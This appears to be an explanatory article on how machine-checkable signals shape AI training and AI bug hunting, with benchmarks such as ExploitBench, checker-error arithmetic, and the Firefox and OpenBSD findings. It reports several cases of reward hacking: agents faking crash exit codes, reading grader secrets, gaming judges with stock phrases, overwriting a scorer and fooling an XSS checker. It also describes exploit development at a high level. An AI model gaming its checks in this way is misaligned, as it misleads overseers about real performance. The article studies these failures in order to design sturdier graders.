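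In database testing, a rule can replace the second program. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) describes one that splits a question into three parts. Suppose a database reports 100 orders in total. The number of orders over $50, the number not over $50, and the number whose total is missing should also add up to 100. If those counts are 60, 30 and 9, the database has made a mistake, and the tester can tell without knowing the right answer. The rule works on any database that answers such questions, and the bugs it catches are logic flaws that raise no error.

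People have to invent these rules, which takes time. Having a machine propose new rules and test them by trial is unreliable, because the trials may accept a false rule, or reject a correct one if every database tested has a bug that breaks it.

A program misuses cryptography when it uses a sound encryption method unsafely, for example by choosing keys that an outsider could guess. Checking the output doesn't reveal this flaw, because messages still encrypt and decrypt correctly and a second implementation with the same key would give the same output. A tool can search the code for known mistakes, such as an obsolete algorithm, but it may also flag harmless uses of that algorithm, such as detecting accidental damage to a file.

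**Timing leaks.** Suppose a door lock's software compares an access code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. A guess with the right first digit takes slightly longer to reject, so an outsider with a good clock could work out the code digit by digit. The rule against this is fairly general, since the time a program takes should not depend on a secret. The trouble is the cost of seeing the effect. If the right digit adds 20 nanoseconds to a reply time that varies at random by about 1,000, then averaging n replies for each of two guesses leaves an uncertainty in the difference of

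1,000 × √(2/n) nanoseconds.

Reducing that to 5 nanoseconds, a quarter of the effect, takes 80,000 replies for each guess, while one run is enough to confirm the caption bug.

In a **design flaw**, the code does what its designers specified, but the specification is wrong. Comparing the program with its specification therefore finds nothing wrong, and neither does comparing it with a second program built from the same specification. Liu and colleagues mention that Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €251 million in December 2024 for a design defect in its access controls that exposed the profiles of 29 million users. To get such a flaw recognized before it does harm, an expert has to persuade the designers that they should have forbidden something they chose to allow.

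### Nine classes compared

The entries below are rough judgements. Those for cryptographic misuse, timing leaks and design flaws rest on reasoning and not on measured error rates.

| Class | Usual check | Works on any program? | False alarms | What it misses | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | Crash or sanitizer report | Yes, if testers can rebuild it | Very rare | Overflows inside one record, long jumps, some stale pointers | Seconds |
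| Injection | Target contacts a listener | Nearly | Rare | Targets that cannot reach the listener | Seconds, plus a running copy |
| Server-side request forgery | Target contacts a listener | Mostly | Some, where fetching addresses is the program's job | Targets that cannot reach the listener | Seconds, plus a running copy |
| Wrong numerical output | Disagreement with a second implementation | Only where one exists | Few, if the specification is exact | Mistakes that both share | Seconds, for two runs |
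| Access control | Planted marker reaches the wrong user | No, it needs the policy | Rare with the right policy | Requests that the policy omits | Seconds, once someone has written the policy |
| Business logic | Written rule, or a person | No | Depends on who judges | Rules that nobody wrote down | Seconds with a rule, a person's time without |
| Cryptographic misuse | Search for known mistakes | Partly | Common | Guessable keys and new mistakes | Seconds |
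| Timing leaks | Statistics on many runs | Yes, once someone marks the secret | Some, from noise | Very small differences | Thousands of runs |
| Design flaws | Expert review | No | Experts may disagree | Unknown | Hours of expert time |

Classes of bugs do differ in verifiability, but the division between memory corruption and logic flaws is only a rough guide. In the table, injection flaws are close to memory corruption. Theft from smart contracts, which has no row there, is also fairly easy to confirm, although it often exploits a logic flaw. Overflows inside a single record, though a form of memory corruption, are closer to business logic flaws in verifiability.

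These exceptions make the argument for uneven growth easier to test. If confirmable signals drive progress, AI systems should improve quickly on injection and on theft from smart contracts, and slowly on memory errors that no tool reports. If they do equally well on memory errors of similar difficulty whether or not a tool reports them, their skill may be better explained by how much they have read about memory corruption.

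## How a confirmable signal affects training

The argument's second premise is that training works best on tasks where a machine can confirm success. Each of the eight attempts on the photo program scored 1 if it produced a memory-error report and 0 otherwise. Real hacking tasks use the same loop, but how much a model learns from them depends on what the checker rewards and what kind of mistakes the checker makes.

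### From environment to reward

An episode is one attempt at a training task, from the first instruction to the final score. Brumley describes how episodes work in the hacking tasks that his employer, the security company Bugcrowd, builds for AI labs. The designer packs a vulnerable program into a container so that every attempt runs against the same program on the same operating system, because an input that crashes one version may do nothing to another. The designer also triggers at least one flaw in advance, which proves that the task can be solved.

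The model gets its instructions from a setup tool and uses other tools to read and write files inside the container. It then submits an input file meant to trigger a flaw, and a grader runs the program on that file and scores the result. Naming a suspicious function receives no credit, because the grader could not distinguish a discovery from a guess.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses the same structure for a benchmark, and much of its design is meant to keep the score accurate. The agent may alter and rebuild its own copy of the program, but the grader runs each submission against copies that the agent cannot change. The agent can ask for a grade as often as it likes within 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one tool use. The grader returns only a list of the steps achieved, so the agent cannot work out the right answer from the grader's error messages.

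These precautions guard against reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing the intended task. In early versions of ExploitBench, an agent could cheat by reading the grader's secrets from the disk or by making the program quit with the exit code that normally follows a memory crash. A grader that checked only exit codes would have counted the fake crash as a success, so the reliability of even a crash signal depends on the grader.

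### A ladder of rewards

Brumley thinks a crash is too low a bar for teaching a model to hack. His steps start with triggering a bug, then move to crashing the program, reading and writing its memory, and finally running the attacker's own code. The later steps matter most in a well-defended program such as V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. V8 keeps its objects in a sandbox, a region of memory meant to contain the damage from a bug, so a crash inside it gives an attacker very little.

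ExploitBench divides the ladder into 16 steps, all of which a machine can check. To check whether an input reaches the faulty code, the grader runs it on a build of V8 that records which lines ran. To check whether the input triggers the bug, the grader runs it on the faulty and repaired versions and compares the results. For memory reading, the grader hides a random number in memory, and the agent's code must return it. For code execution, the grader picks a random name, and the agent's code must give that name to V8's main thread, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. The grader repeats its tests three times with new random values, so an agent cannot pass by memorising an answer.

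A ladder helps most when a task is hard. Suppose a model makes eight attempts on a V8 bug and none of them achieves code execution. If only code execution counts, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. On the ladder, five attempts might earn 2 points each for only reaching the faulty code, two might earn 5 each for triggering the bug and crashing the engine, and one might earn 9 for gaining control of memory inside the sandbox. The average is 3.625, so training makes the 9-point attempt much more likely, the 5-point attempts slightly more likely and the 2-point attempts less likely.

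*Mastermind* (2026) uses this kind of graded feedback to train a model to propose strategies for reproducing known vulnerabilities. An agent with fixed weights then tries to carry out the strategies. The rewards come from milestones in CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 real projects.

Partial credit would be harder to design for the mug shop. A grader could give points for reaching the checkout code and for changing an order's total, but customers routinely do both. Only the last step, producing a total that the shop should never allow, shows a flaw.

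### What the ladder measured on V8

Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known V8 bugs. They gave each agent a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark measures how well a model exploits a known bug rather than how well it finds one. Each model had three runs per bug. For five of the nine models, the table counts the bugs on which at least one run reached each stage.

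| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that stopped at triggering the bug would show Mythos Preview moderately ahead of GPT-5.5, but the full ladder shows a much larger gap.

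Published figures disagree on how many of the 41 bugs Mythos and GPT-5.5 exploited to achieve code execution. In his talk, Brumley credits Mythos with 30 and GPT-5.5 with 68%, or about 28. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives 21 for Mythos, with occasional hints during the run, and two for GPT-5.5. Bugcrowd also gives two for GPT-5.5. Extra runs and hints could explain small differences, but not a jump from two to 28. The paper documents its method most fully, so its figures deserve the most weight.

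Some V8 bugs make the engine's compiler produce wrong machine instructions. These bugs rarely cause crashes, so sanitizers and crash comparisons both miss them. The eight publicly available models gained no control over V8 through any of these bugs. They did better on bugs in WebAssembly, a compact code format for browsers, where V8 treated one type of data as another. Mythos Preview achieved code execution with both kinds of bug.

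The argument for uneven growth would predict that pattern for the weaker models, but Lee and Brumley explain it differently. They say compiler bugs require reasoning about many stages of optimisation and when each one runs, while the WebAssembly bugs involve less code and shorter routes to control. Compiler bugs both cause fewer crashes and demand more reasoning, so the benchmark cannot show which difference limited the weaker models. The type of bug mattered much less for Mythos Preview.

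### When the easiest bug earns full marks

Real programs usually contain several bugs, including some the task designer does not know about. Brumley warns that if every crash earns the same reward, a model can keep submitting the easiest bug and never learn to look for the others. This is reward hacking even though the crashes are real, because the designer wanted the model to learn to search for bugs.

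Designers cannot easily avoid this by choosing programs with a single bug. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between machines, with target programs that specialists wrote by hand. Brumley reports that half of those programs contained unknown vulnerabilities, even though DARPA had spent $60 million on designing the contest. Telling the model which bug to find also works badly, because a hint that names the faulty function removes much of the search.

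His solution is the audit task, which asks the model to find all the vulnerabilities in a program without saying whether there are any or how many. The model can submit many inputs. The grader runs each one and groups those that crash the program in the same place, so ten inputs that trigger one bug count as one discovery. If an input reveals a bug the designer did not know about, the grader adds the bug to the list of known bugs.

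The score, as Brumley suggests, is recall (the share of known bugs that the model found) multiplied by precision (the share of its submissions that were valid). Suppose the designer knows of five bugs in the photo program. A model that submits only the caption bug has a recall of 1/5 and a precision of 1, so it scores 0.2. If it submitted 19 useless files as well, its precision would fall to 1/20 and its score to 0.01. Another model submits four files. Two trigger different known bugs, one triggers a bug nobody knew about, and one does nothing. The list now has six bugs, so recall is 3/6, precision is 3/4 and the score is 0.375.

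Audit tasks depend on the crash signal. The grader can add a new bug to its list only because AddressSanitizer can confirm a previously unknown memory error. If the model reported a new logic flaw, the grader would have nothing to check it against.

### The arithmetic of an unreliable checker

If a checker accepts a real finding with probability a and a false one with probability b, real findings earn an average reward of a and false ones earn b. The model can learn to favor real findings only from the gap between these rewards, a − b, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often.

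Random variation between attempts obscures the gap. If the reward for one attempt has a standard deviation of σ, then comparing n real findings with n false ones leaves an uncertainty of σ × √(2/n), the same formula as for the door lock. To keep that uncertainty at a fixed fraction f of the gap, training needs

n = 2σ² / (f² × (a − b)²).

If σ stays the same, the number of samples needed grows as 1/(a − b)². A checker with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4 requires about four times as many samples as a perfect one, and a checker with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 requires 100 times as many.

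A gap of 0.5 is realistic for a language-model checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. Treated as error rates, these figures give a = 0.838 and b = 0.336, a gap of 0.502. A simple rule-based checker on the same problems had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, for a gap of about 0.9.

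In practice σ changes too, and on hard tasks this increases the number of extra samples that false positives require. Suppose only one attempt in ten finds a real bug. A perfect checker accepts 10% of the attempts, so the variance of the reward is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The checker with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4 accepts 45% of them, which raises the variance to 0.2475. Training then needs about 11 times as many samples as with a perfect checker, rather than the four times it would need if σ stayed fixed. A checker with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 has the same gap but rejects more real findings and accepts fewer false ones, and it needs only about six times as many samples as a perfect checker.

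*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same dependence on the gap divided by the standard deviation. In its model, a negative gap makes the trained model worse, while any positive gap eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker, though in practice a lab stops training at some point. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments on writing programs, the final score was 20.8 with a perfect checker. With a gap of 0.3, it was 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives.

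Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, where they trained a model on short Python problems and randomly corrupted the rewards. At noise rates of up to 20%, the model's average result stayed within one percentage point of training with clean rewards, though the margin of error allows for larger losses.

If errors are random, trainers can also estimate how often they occur and adjust the rewards to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) analysed such a correction, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) adapts the idea to language models.

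By this arithmetic, a noisy checker could produce either a constant lag or slower growth. Suppose a lab doubles the number of training attempts it can run every six months. If logic flaws need four times as many attempts as memory corruption, they stay a year behind. The lag is constant only while the gap between a and b stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker with no reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them. If checkers for logic flaws get worse in the same way as AI hackers improve, the gap shrinks and ability on logic flaws grows more slowly. If the gap closes completely, improvement through that checker stops.

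### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The arithmetic depends on a and b staying fixed during training, as they do if the errors are random. A systematic error depends on something in the model's output, such as a word or a format, so the model can learn to produce more of whatever causes it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They deliberately added errors to a perfect checker. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and the model learned to open with that word. It still got most of the sums right, but it stopped improving at 64.3% correct, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% for training without the added errors.

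When the word "python" triggered false positives from the checker, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned to write Python code it could not run, and then made up the result. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse like this even if the checker makes very few mistakes at the start, because the model learns to trigger them more often. Systematic false negatives did much less damage. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and reached nearly the same final accuracy.

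Suppose a lab trains a model on the mug shop with a checker that accepts any order with a negative total as proof of a flaw. The checker correctly accepts the order for −3 mugs, but it also accepts ordinary refunds. At first, perhaps one attempt in fifty is a refund, so the checker looks accurate. But arranging a refund is easier than finding a flaw and earns the same reward, so training makes refunds more common. Eventually almost every attempt is a refund that earns full marks, and the model has stopped looking for flaws.

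Language-model judges have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers that opened with phrases typical of careful reasoning. When a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Memory corruption has an advantage in training because AddressSanitizer's mistakes are nearly all missed bugs, not false alarms. A model trained on its reports might learn to ignore overflows inside a single record, which earn no reward, but it could not earn rewards by inventing bugs. The advantage disappears if the model can tamper with the checker. In one experiment in the survey, a model that could overwrite the program that scored its code did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

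Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents that act over many steps, so these results may not carry over to hacking.

### Training on flaws that someone has already fixed

The main objection to the second premise is that a model needs an automatic checker only during training, not when it later searches a new program for bugs. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post, gives the example of competition mathematics. No program can check a solution without the answer key, but trainers have the key for old problems, and the trained model can then solve new ones without it.

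For logic flaws, past patches can serve as the answer key. The patch for Shopizer, the shop program that accepted negative quantities, changes any negative quantity to 1. A training environment could include the program with and without the patch and show the agent only the unpatched version. If the agent submits a script that orders −3 mugs at $20, the total is −$60 on the unpatched version and $20 on the patched one, and the grader gives a reward because the totals differ. An order for two mugs comes to $40 on both versions and earns no reward. The grader needs no written rule about quantities because the patch already contains it.

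This check can be very accurate if it is set up carefully. If the repaired release also changed the wording of the confirmation page, any order would give different results on the two versions, and the model would earn rewards without finding a bug. To prevent this, the designer has to either build two versions that differ only in the patch or compare only results that matter, such as totals and permissions. This takes human work for each program, while one sanitizer works on thousands.

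Patched pairs, which are the vulnerable and fixed versions of the same program, also reward only the flaw that someone fixed. If an agent finds that customers can combine two discount codes that a shop's owner meant to keep separate, it gets no reward for this real flaw, because both versions of the shop allow it. Training then discourages the agent from looking for similar flaws. An audit task can reward the discovery of unexpected memory errors, but not of unexpected logic flaws.

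Patches are a biased sample of flaws, since people can fix only the flaws they have noticed. The flaw and its patch may also appear in the model's training text, in which case the model can earn the reward by recalling them. Brumley reduces this risk for memory bugs by building tasks from newly discovered vulnerabilities. To do the same with a new logic flaw, a person would first have to recognise it and write the patch.

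The objection is partly right. Trainers can get a confirmable signal for logic flaws, so a model could in principle learn to find them, but each task takes more work to build and covers less. A model trained on the shop would not learn another shop's rules, though it might learn to try negative numbers wherever a program asks for a quantity. The argument's fourth premise concerns how far such habits carry over to new programs.

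### Attempts to train on logic flaws

Researchers have begun training models to find logic flaws. Lazar and Biyikli's 2025 talk, *Autonomous Discovery of Logic-based API Vulnerabilities*, presented work on APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests. Lazar's company, Alkonos, trains models to find these flaws by sending requests to an API without seeing its code. The talk's listing describes the goal but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the training works.

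Other projects score a model's explanation of a flaw without running any code. *VULPO* (2025) gives a language-model judge the public description of a vulnerability, the programmer's note on the patch and the code changes. The judge uses them to score the trained model's analysis on several dimensions. Because the method does not need a crash, it should work as well for a missing permission check as for a buffer overflow. But it has the weaknesses of language-model judges, and it rewards describing a flaw, which is easier than demonstrating one.

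*From SFT to RL* (2026) compares three rewards for this kind of training. One checks only whether the model correctly judges whether code is vulnerable. If half the examples are vulnerable, a model that guesses is right half the time, so b is 0.5 and training needs roughly four times as many samples as with a perfect checker. Another requires the correct type of vulnerability. The paper warns that a model can earn this reward by naming a common type, such as buffer overflow, for the wrong reasons. It recommends having a judge score the model's reasoning against a detailed rubric.

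*RECEIPT* (2026) proposes a check for cross-site scripting, which does not crash the program. The check does not rely on a model's judgement, is meant to resist reward hacking, and covers agents that can read the program's source code. It extends confirmable signals to more injection bugs, which were already among the easier classes to confirm, but not to bugs that break the rules of an individual business.

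The supply of training tasks is also growing. Bugcrowd (2026) advertises hundreds of thousands of environments built from vulnerabilities in open-source software and says that leading AI companies already use them. These are a vendor's claims, and Bugcrowd doesn't break the total down by type of bug. But Brumley says his pipeline turns newly found vulnerabilities into tasks once it has an input that demonstrates each one. This probably favours bugs that a machine can confirm.

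### Hacking skill without explicit training

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements rather than explicit training in hacking. They say the same improvements made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities.

The researchers ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third tier once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

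If the statement is accurate, the crash signal cannot explain this gain through rewards for hacking, because Anthropic did not set out to give any. That weakens the second premise as an explanation for a lead on memory corruption. However, the statement does not entirely rule out such rewards, because a lab can include security puzzles among thousands of general programming tasks without making hacking a training goal.

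The broader claim that models learn best from confirmable tasks still holds, since the tests used in general training on code are also a confirmable signal. It is unclear whether they would favour memory corruption. They mostly check whether a program gives the right answers, which is closer to looking for logic flaws than for stray memory accesses. But the tests supply the rule the program should follow, while an agent looking for a logic flaw in the mug shop has to work out the rule itself.

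The effect of the crash signal on training could become more visible as labs start to train models explicitly to hack. Labs can already generate memory corruption tasks in bulk and grade them automatically, while logic flaw tasks need a patch and someone to prepare the comparison. A direct test would give two copies of one model equal amounts of training, one on memory bugs with a sanitizer and the other on logic flaws paired with their patches, and then test both copies on both kinds of bug. If each copy improved equally on new bugs of the kind it trained on, the crash signal would matter to training mainly because it makes tasks easier to build.

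## How a confirmable signal affects the search for bugs

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so finding more bugs with it means running it more often. The argument's third premise is that these extra runs should help most where a machine can tell which ones succeeded.

### Generating and filtering

People who hunt for bugs with AI at scale usually start many agents on the same program, often one per file, then check every bug the agents propose and discard those that fail. Most of these proposals can be wrong without doing any harm, as long as the check removes the wrong ones.

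Suppose agents reading a large program produce 1,000 candidate bugs, 20 of them real, and the check passes 18 of the real ones (90%). The usefulness of the final list depends on how many of the 980 false candidates also pass.

| Share of false candidates that the check passes | Real reports | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 18 | About 10 | 65% |
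| 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

Even after a check rejects nine out of ten false candidates, the remaining false ones outnumber the real bugs by more than five to one, because false candidates are so common.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, which builds AI hacking agents, illustrates the problem of false positives with a medical test in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025). The test is 99% accurate, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, about 100 healthy ones test positive along with the one who is ill, so a positive result means only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so a check for them has to be extremely accurate.

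In general, if a share r of the candidates is real, and a and b are again the chances that the check accepts a real finding and a false one, then

share of reports that are real = r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b).

The difference between a and b mattered for training, but searching depends mostly on their ratio. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, training on tasks that the model solves half the time needs only about 1.6 times as many attempts as with a perfect checker. In the search above, five out of six reports that pass the same check are false. A check can therefore be good enough for training but poor for searching, because trainers can choose tasks of a suitable difficulty, whereas bugs in real software are rare.

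The share r also changes over time. If the program's owners fix half of the 20 bugs and the agents again produce 1,000 candidates, the check with a 1% false-alarm rate gives 9 real reports and about 10 false ones, so the share of reports that are real drops from 65% to 48%. A check with no false alarms also finds fewer bugs the second time, but all its reports are still real. A better model raises r. If 200 of its 1,000 candidates were real, 69% of the reports would be real even with the check that has a 10% false-alarm rate.

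### What more spending buys

Someone has to spend time on each false report to find out that it is false. Suppose, with invented prices, that each candidate costs $1 of computing and each report costs $100 of an expert's time. Each real bug then costs $156 to find using the check with no false alarms and $700 using the one with a 10% false-alarm rate. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the first figure falls to $106 but the second falls only to $650, because nearly all of the $700 pays for the expert's time.

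If people trust the check enough to skip the expert, each real bug costs $56, or under $6 with cheaper computing. In that case, as Heelan argued, the number of tokens an attacker can afford matters more than the number of hackers.

The designer of a check can often reduce false alarms by accepting more missed bugs, or the reverse. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of a flaw that lets an outsider read files on a server. A lenient check requires one request that returns a well-known system file. A strict check requires a script that can fetch any file the checker names, which is harder to fake, but some real flaws don't allow it. In the search above, a strict check that passed only 60% of the real bugs and 0.1% of the false ones would give 12 real reports and one false one. A reviewer with time for 30 reports would find 12 real bugs in that list, but only about five in 30 reports picked from the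 lenient check's 116.

XBOW's checks use ordinary code because its researchers found that asking a language model whether a vulnerability is real gives very high false-alarm rates. Letting the model run commands does not solve this problem. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent made a quoting mistake and read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's. He acknowledges that models may learn to judge their own findings, as some already do with mathematical proofs.

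XBOW tried the method on ready-packaged web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of software. It planted secret codes in them and attacked each one 100 times for each of four types of flaw. By August 2025, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues waiting. Dolan-Gavitt says the hardest part to automate was tracking down maintainers and sending them reports. These results show that the method isn't limited to memory corruption. But 46% of the reported vulnerabilities were one form of cross-site scripting, and nearly all the others were also of types that code can confirm. Dolan-Gavitt lists business logic among the types that are inherently difficult to validate automatically.

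### One hundred runs without a check

Heelan (2025) also searched for a memory bug without any check to confirm what the model reported. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes sending source code to OpenAI's o3 model and reading its responses. The model had no tools, so it could not run anything. The target was ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan already knew of one bug there, in which the kernel keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it.

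He first gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, including everything needed to find the known bug, and ran the request 100 times. The model found the bug in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66 and reported a false bug in 28. (The counts add up to 102.) About 22% of its bug reports were correct. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

Given about 12,000 lines of code, closer to what an automated system would have to handle, o3 found the known bug once in 100 runs. Among the other reports, Heelan noticed a similar bug he had not known about, which arises when one connection logs off while another is still using the same session. He puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, close to the 20 real bugs in 1,000 candidates assumed above.

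He also learned from the new report that his proposed fix for the first bug was not enough. When he went back to the earlier runs, he found the same problem described in some of them. He doubts that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice it, given how many were wrong. In a reply to a reader, he writes that with a way to verify solutions, it would not matter if the model produced "99% nonsense", because the nonsense would be filtered out.

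Even a 2025 model could find this memory corruption bug in a difficult setting without a confirmable signal. Without one, Heelan had to spend time reading the runs, which one person can do for 100 runs but not for 10,000.

### The QuickJS exploits

Heelan's later experiment had a check that was almost impossible to fool. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Heelan then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to turn the flaw into working exploits in six scenarios. The scenarios varied the protections around the program, the constraints on the agent and the goal, such as starting a command shell, writing a file or connecting to another machine.

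Heelan's verification program checked for a shell by testing for a network connection, which the interpreter could not open. It ran the agent's exploit, then sent a command that would make any shell that had started connect to a port on the test machine.

The agents wrote more than 40 exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Each agent had ten runs with a limit of 30 million tokens, which Heelan prices at about $30 per run for Opus 4.5, and most of the challenges took less than an hour. In the hardest, the agent had to write a chosen text to a chosen file, even though Heelan had removed the interpreter's built-in file functions and turned on several layers of protection. GPT-5.2 did it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents working in parallel.

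As the challenges got harder, he could keep finding solutions by using more tokens, and he ran out of budget before the models stopped succeeding. This is what we would expect for a task with a good check if the premise holds. But the experiment didn't include agents working without the check, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to it. The experiment also tested exploiting bugs rather than finding them, and almost any exploitation goal can be turned into a yes-or-no test.

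Heelan cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. He also notes that the exploits used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, rather than breaking any protection in a new way.

A vendor's account suggests how much the size of the target matters. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, a security researcher asked Claude Opus to attack the outdated copy of Chrome's V8 engine inside the chat program Discord. The model succeeded, but it took a week, 2.3 billion tokens, $2,283 and about 20 hours of the researcher's time, spent stopping sessions that were going in circles and steering the model towards better ideas. Success was as easy to confirm as with QuickJS, since the exploit had to open the computer's calculator, but the model fell short on Heelan's other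 condition, the competence to search without help. Lee and Brumley's later results for Mythos Preview on V8 suggest that newer models are more competent at this.

### AddressSanitizer and Firefox

The best evidence of a nearly perfect filter for finding bugs comes from Firefox. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla, the browser's maker, 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real. They credit AddressSanitizer, which they say separates real bugs from hallucinations "perfectly". Having no errors in 112 reports is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the filter is perfect. If the reports were independent, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence.

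Not every real bug is a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software, reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times more than it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The Firefox 148 total was therefore at most 27. Unless Mozilla handled many of the 112 bugs in other releases, most of them were real bugs with little importance for security.

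Mozilla's engineers built their own scaffold, first with Opus 4.6 and then with Mythos Preview, and gave each isolated virtual machine one file to examine. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, one of the engineers, on why memory corruption is easy to validate: "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't". If an agent hasn't triggered it, the scaffold prompts the agent to keep working until it does.

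An agent can also use the check during a run to correct failed attempts, whereas a filter at the end can only discard candidates. The agent may have found a real bug but got the test file slightly wrong, as with the old length field in the photo program. If each attempt at the file independently works half the time, one attempt confirms 50% of the real bugs and four confirm 94%. The mug shop has no equally reliable signal for when to stop, because an agent waiting for a negative total could stop at an ordinary refund.

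Even AddressSanitizer leaves some room for false positives. Mozilla saw fewer than 15, mostly because the agent had changed some precondition to trigger the problem, such as turning on a setting meant for testing. AddressSanitizer had correctly detected a memory error, but no attacker could have created those conditions. The engineers adjusted the scaffold after each case. If the 15 false positives and the 271 real bugs come from the same searches, about 95% of the reports were good.

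Agents find such gaps in other checks too. To confirm cross-site scripting, XBOW's checker opened a web address supplied by the agent and looked for a pop-up message. The checker did not verify the type of address, so an agent submitted one that produced the pop-up by itself, without exploiting a flaw in any website. Dolan-Gavitt remarks that cheating is easier than finding an unknown vulnerability, but he considers planted secrets a fairly robust check.

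A reliable check also makes failed attacks informative. Mozilla's agents repeatedly tried a method of escaping Firefox's sandbox that outside researchers had used successfully in earlier years. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block it. Without a clear test of success, the engineers would have found it harder to tell whether the defence had held or the agents had escaped unnoticed.

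### Why Anthropic started with memory bugs

Anthropic's choice of targets shows that a good way to confirm bugs affects where people search as well as what they find. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons for concentrating on memory bugs, roughly in order of priority. First, the most important systems, such as operating systems and browsers, are written in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory themselves. Second, people have audited those systems so often that the remaining bugs are hard to find, which makes them a good test of a model. Third, memory bugs are easy to verify. Fourth, the team has experience with memory corruption, which lets it validate findings faster.

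Two of the four reasons are about checking, but neither ranks first. Anthropic would probably have started with memory bugs even if they had been somewhat harder to confirm. The long list of memory bugs that Mythos Preview found therefore partly reflects the kind of code the researchers chose.

The reported costs resemble the generate-and-filter arithmetic. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost at most about $500 in computing. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old bug that lets an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, the video library,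 cost roughly $10,000.

### How many findings people have checked

Anthropic has since applied the same method at a much larger scale, running Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, the model had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic projects that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 will deserve that rating, and says that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch the findings.

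The projection treats the assessed bugs as typical of the rest. Echo, a software supply-chain company, disputes this in an analysis of findings of every severity, reported by Help Net Security. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates, and nobody outside Anthropic had checked the rest. The 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, so the high share of real bugs among them may only reflect the quality of the best candidates.

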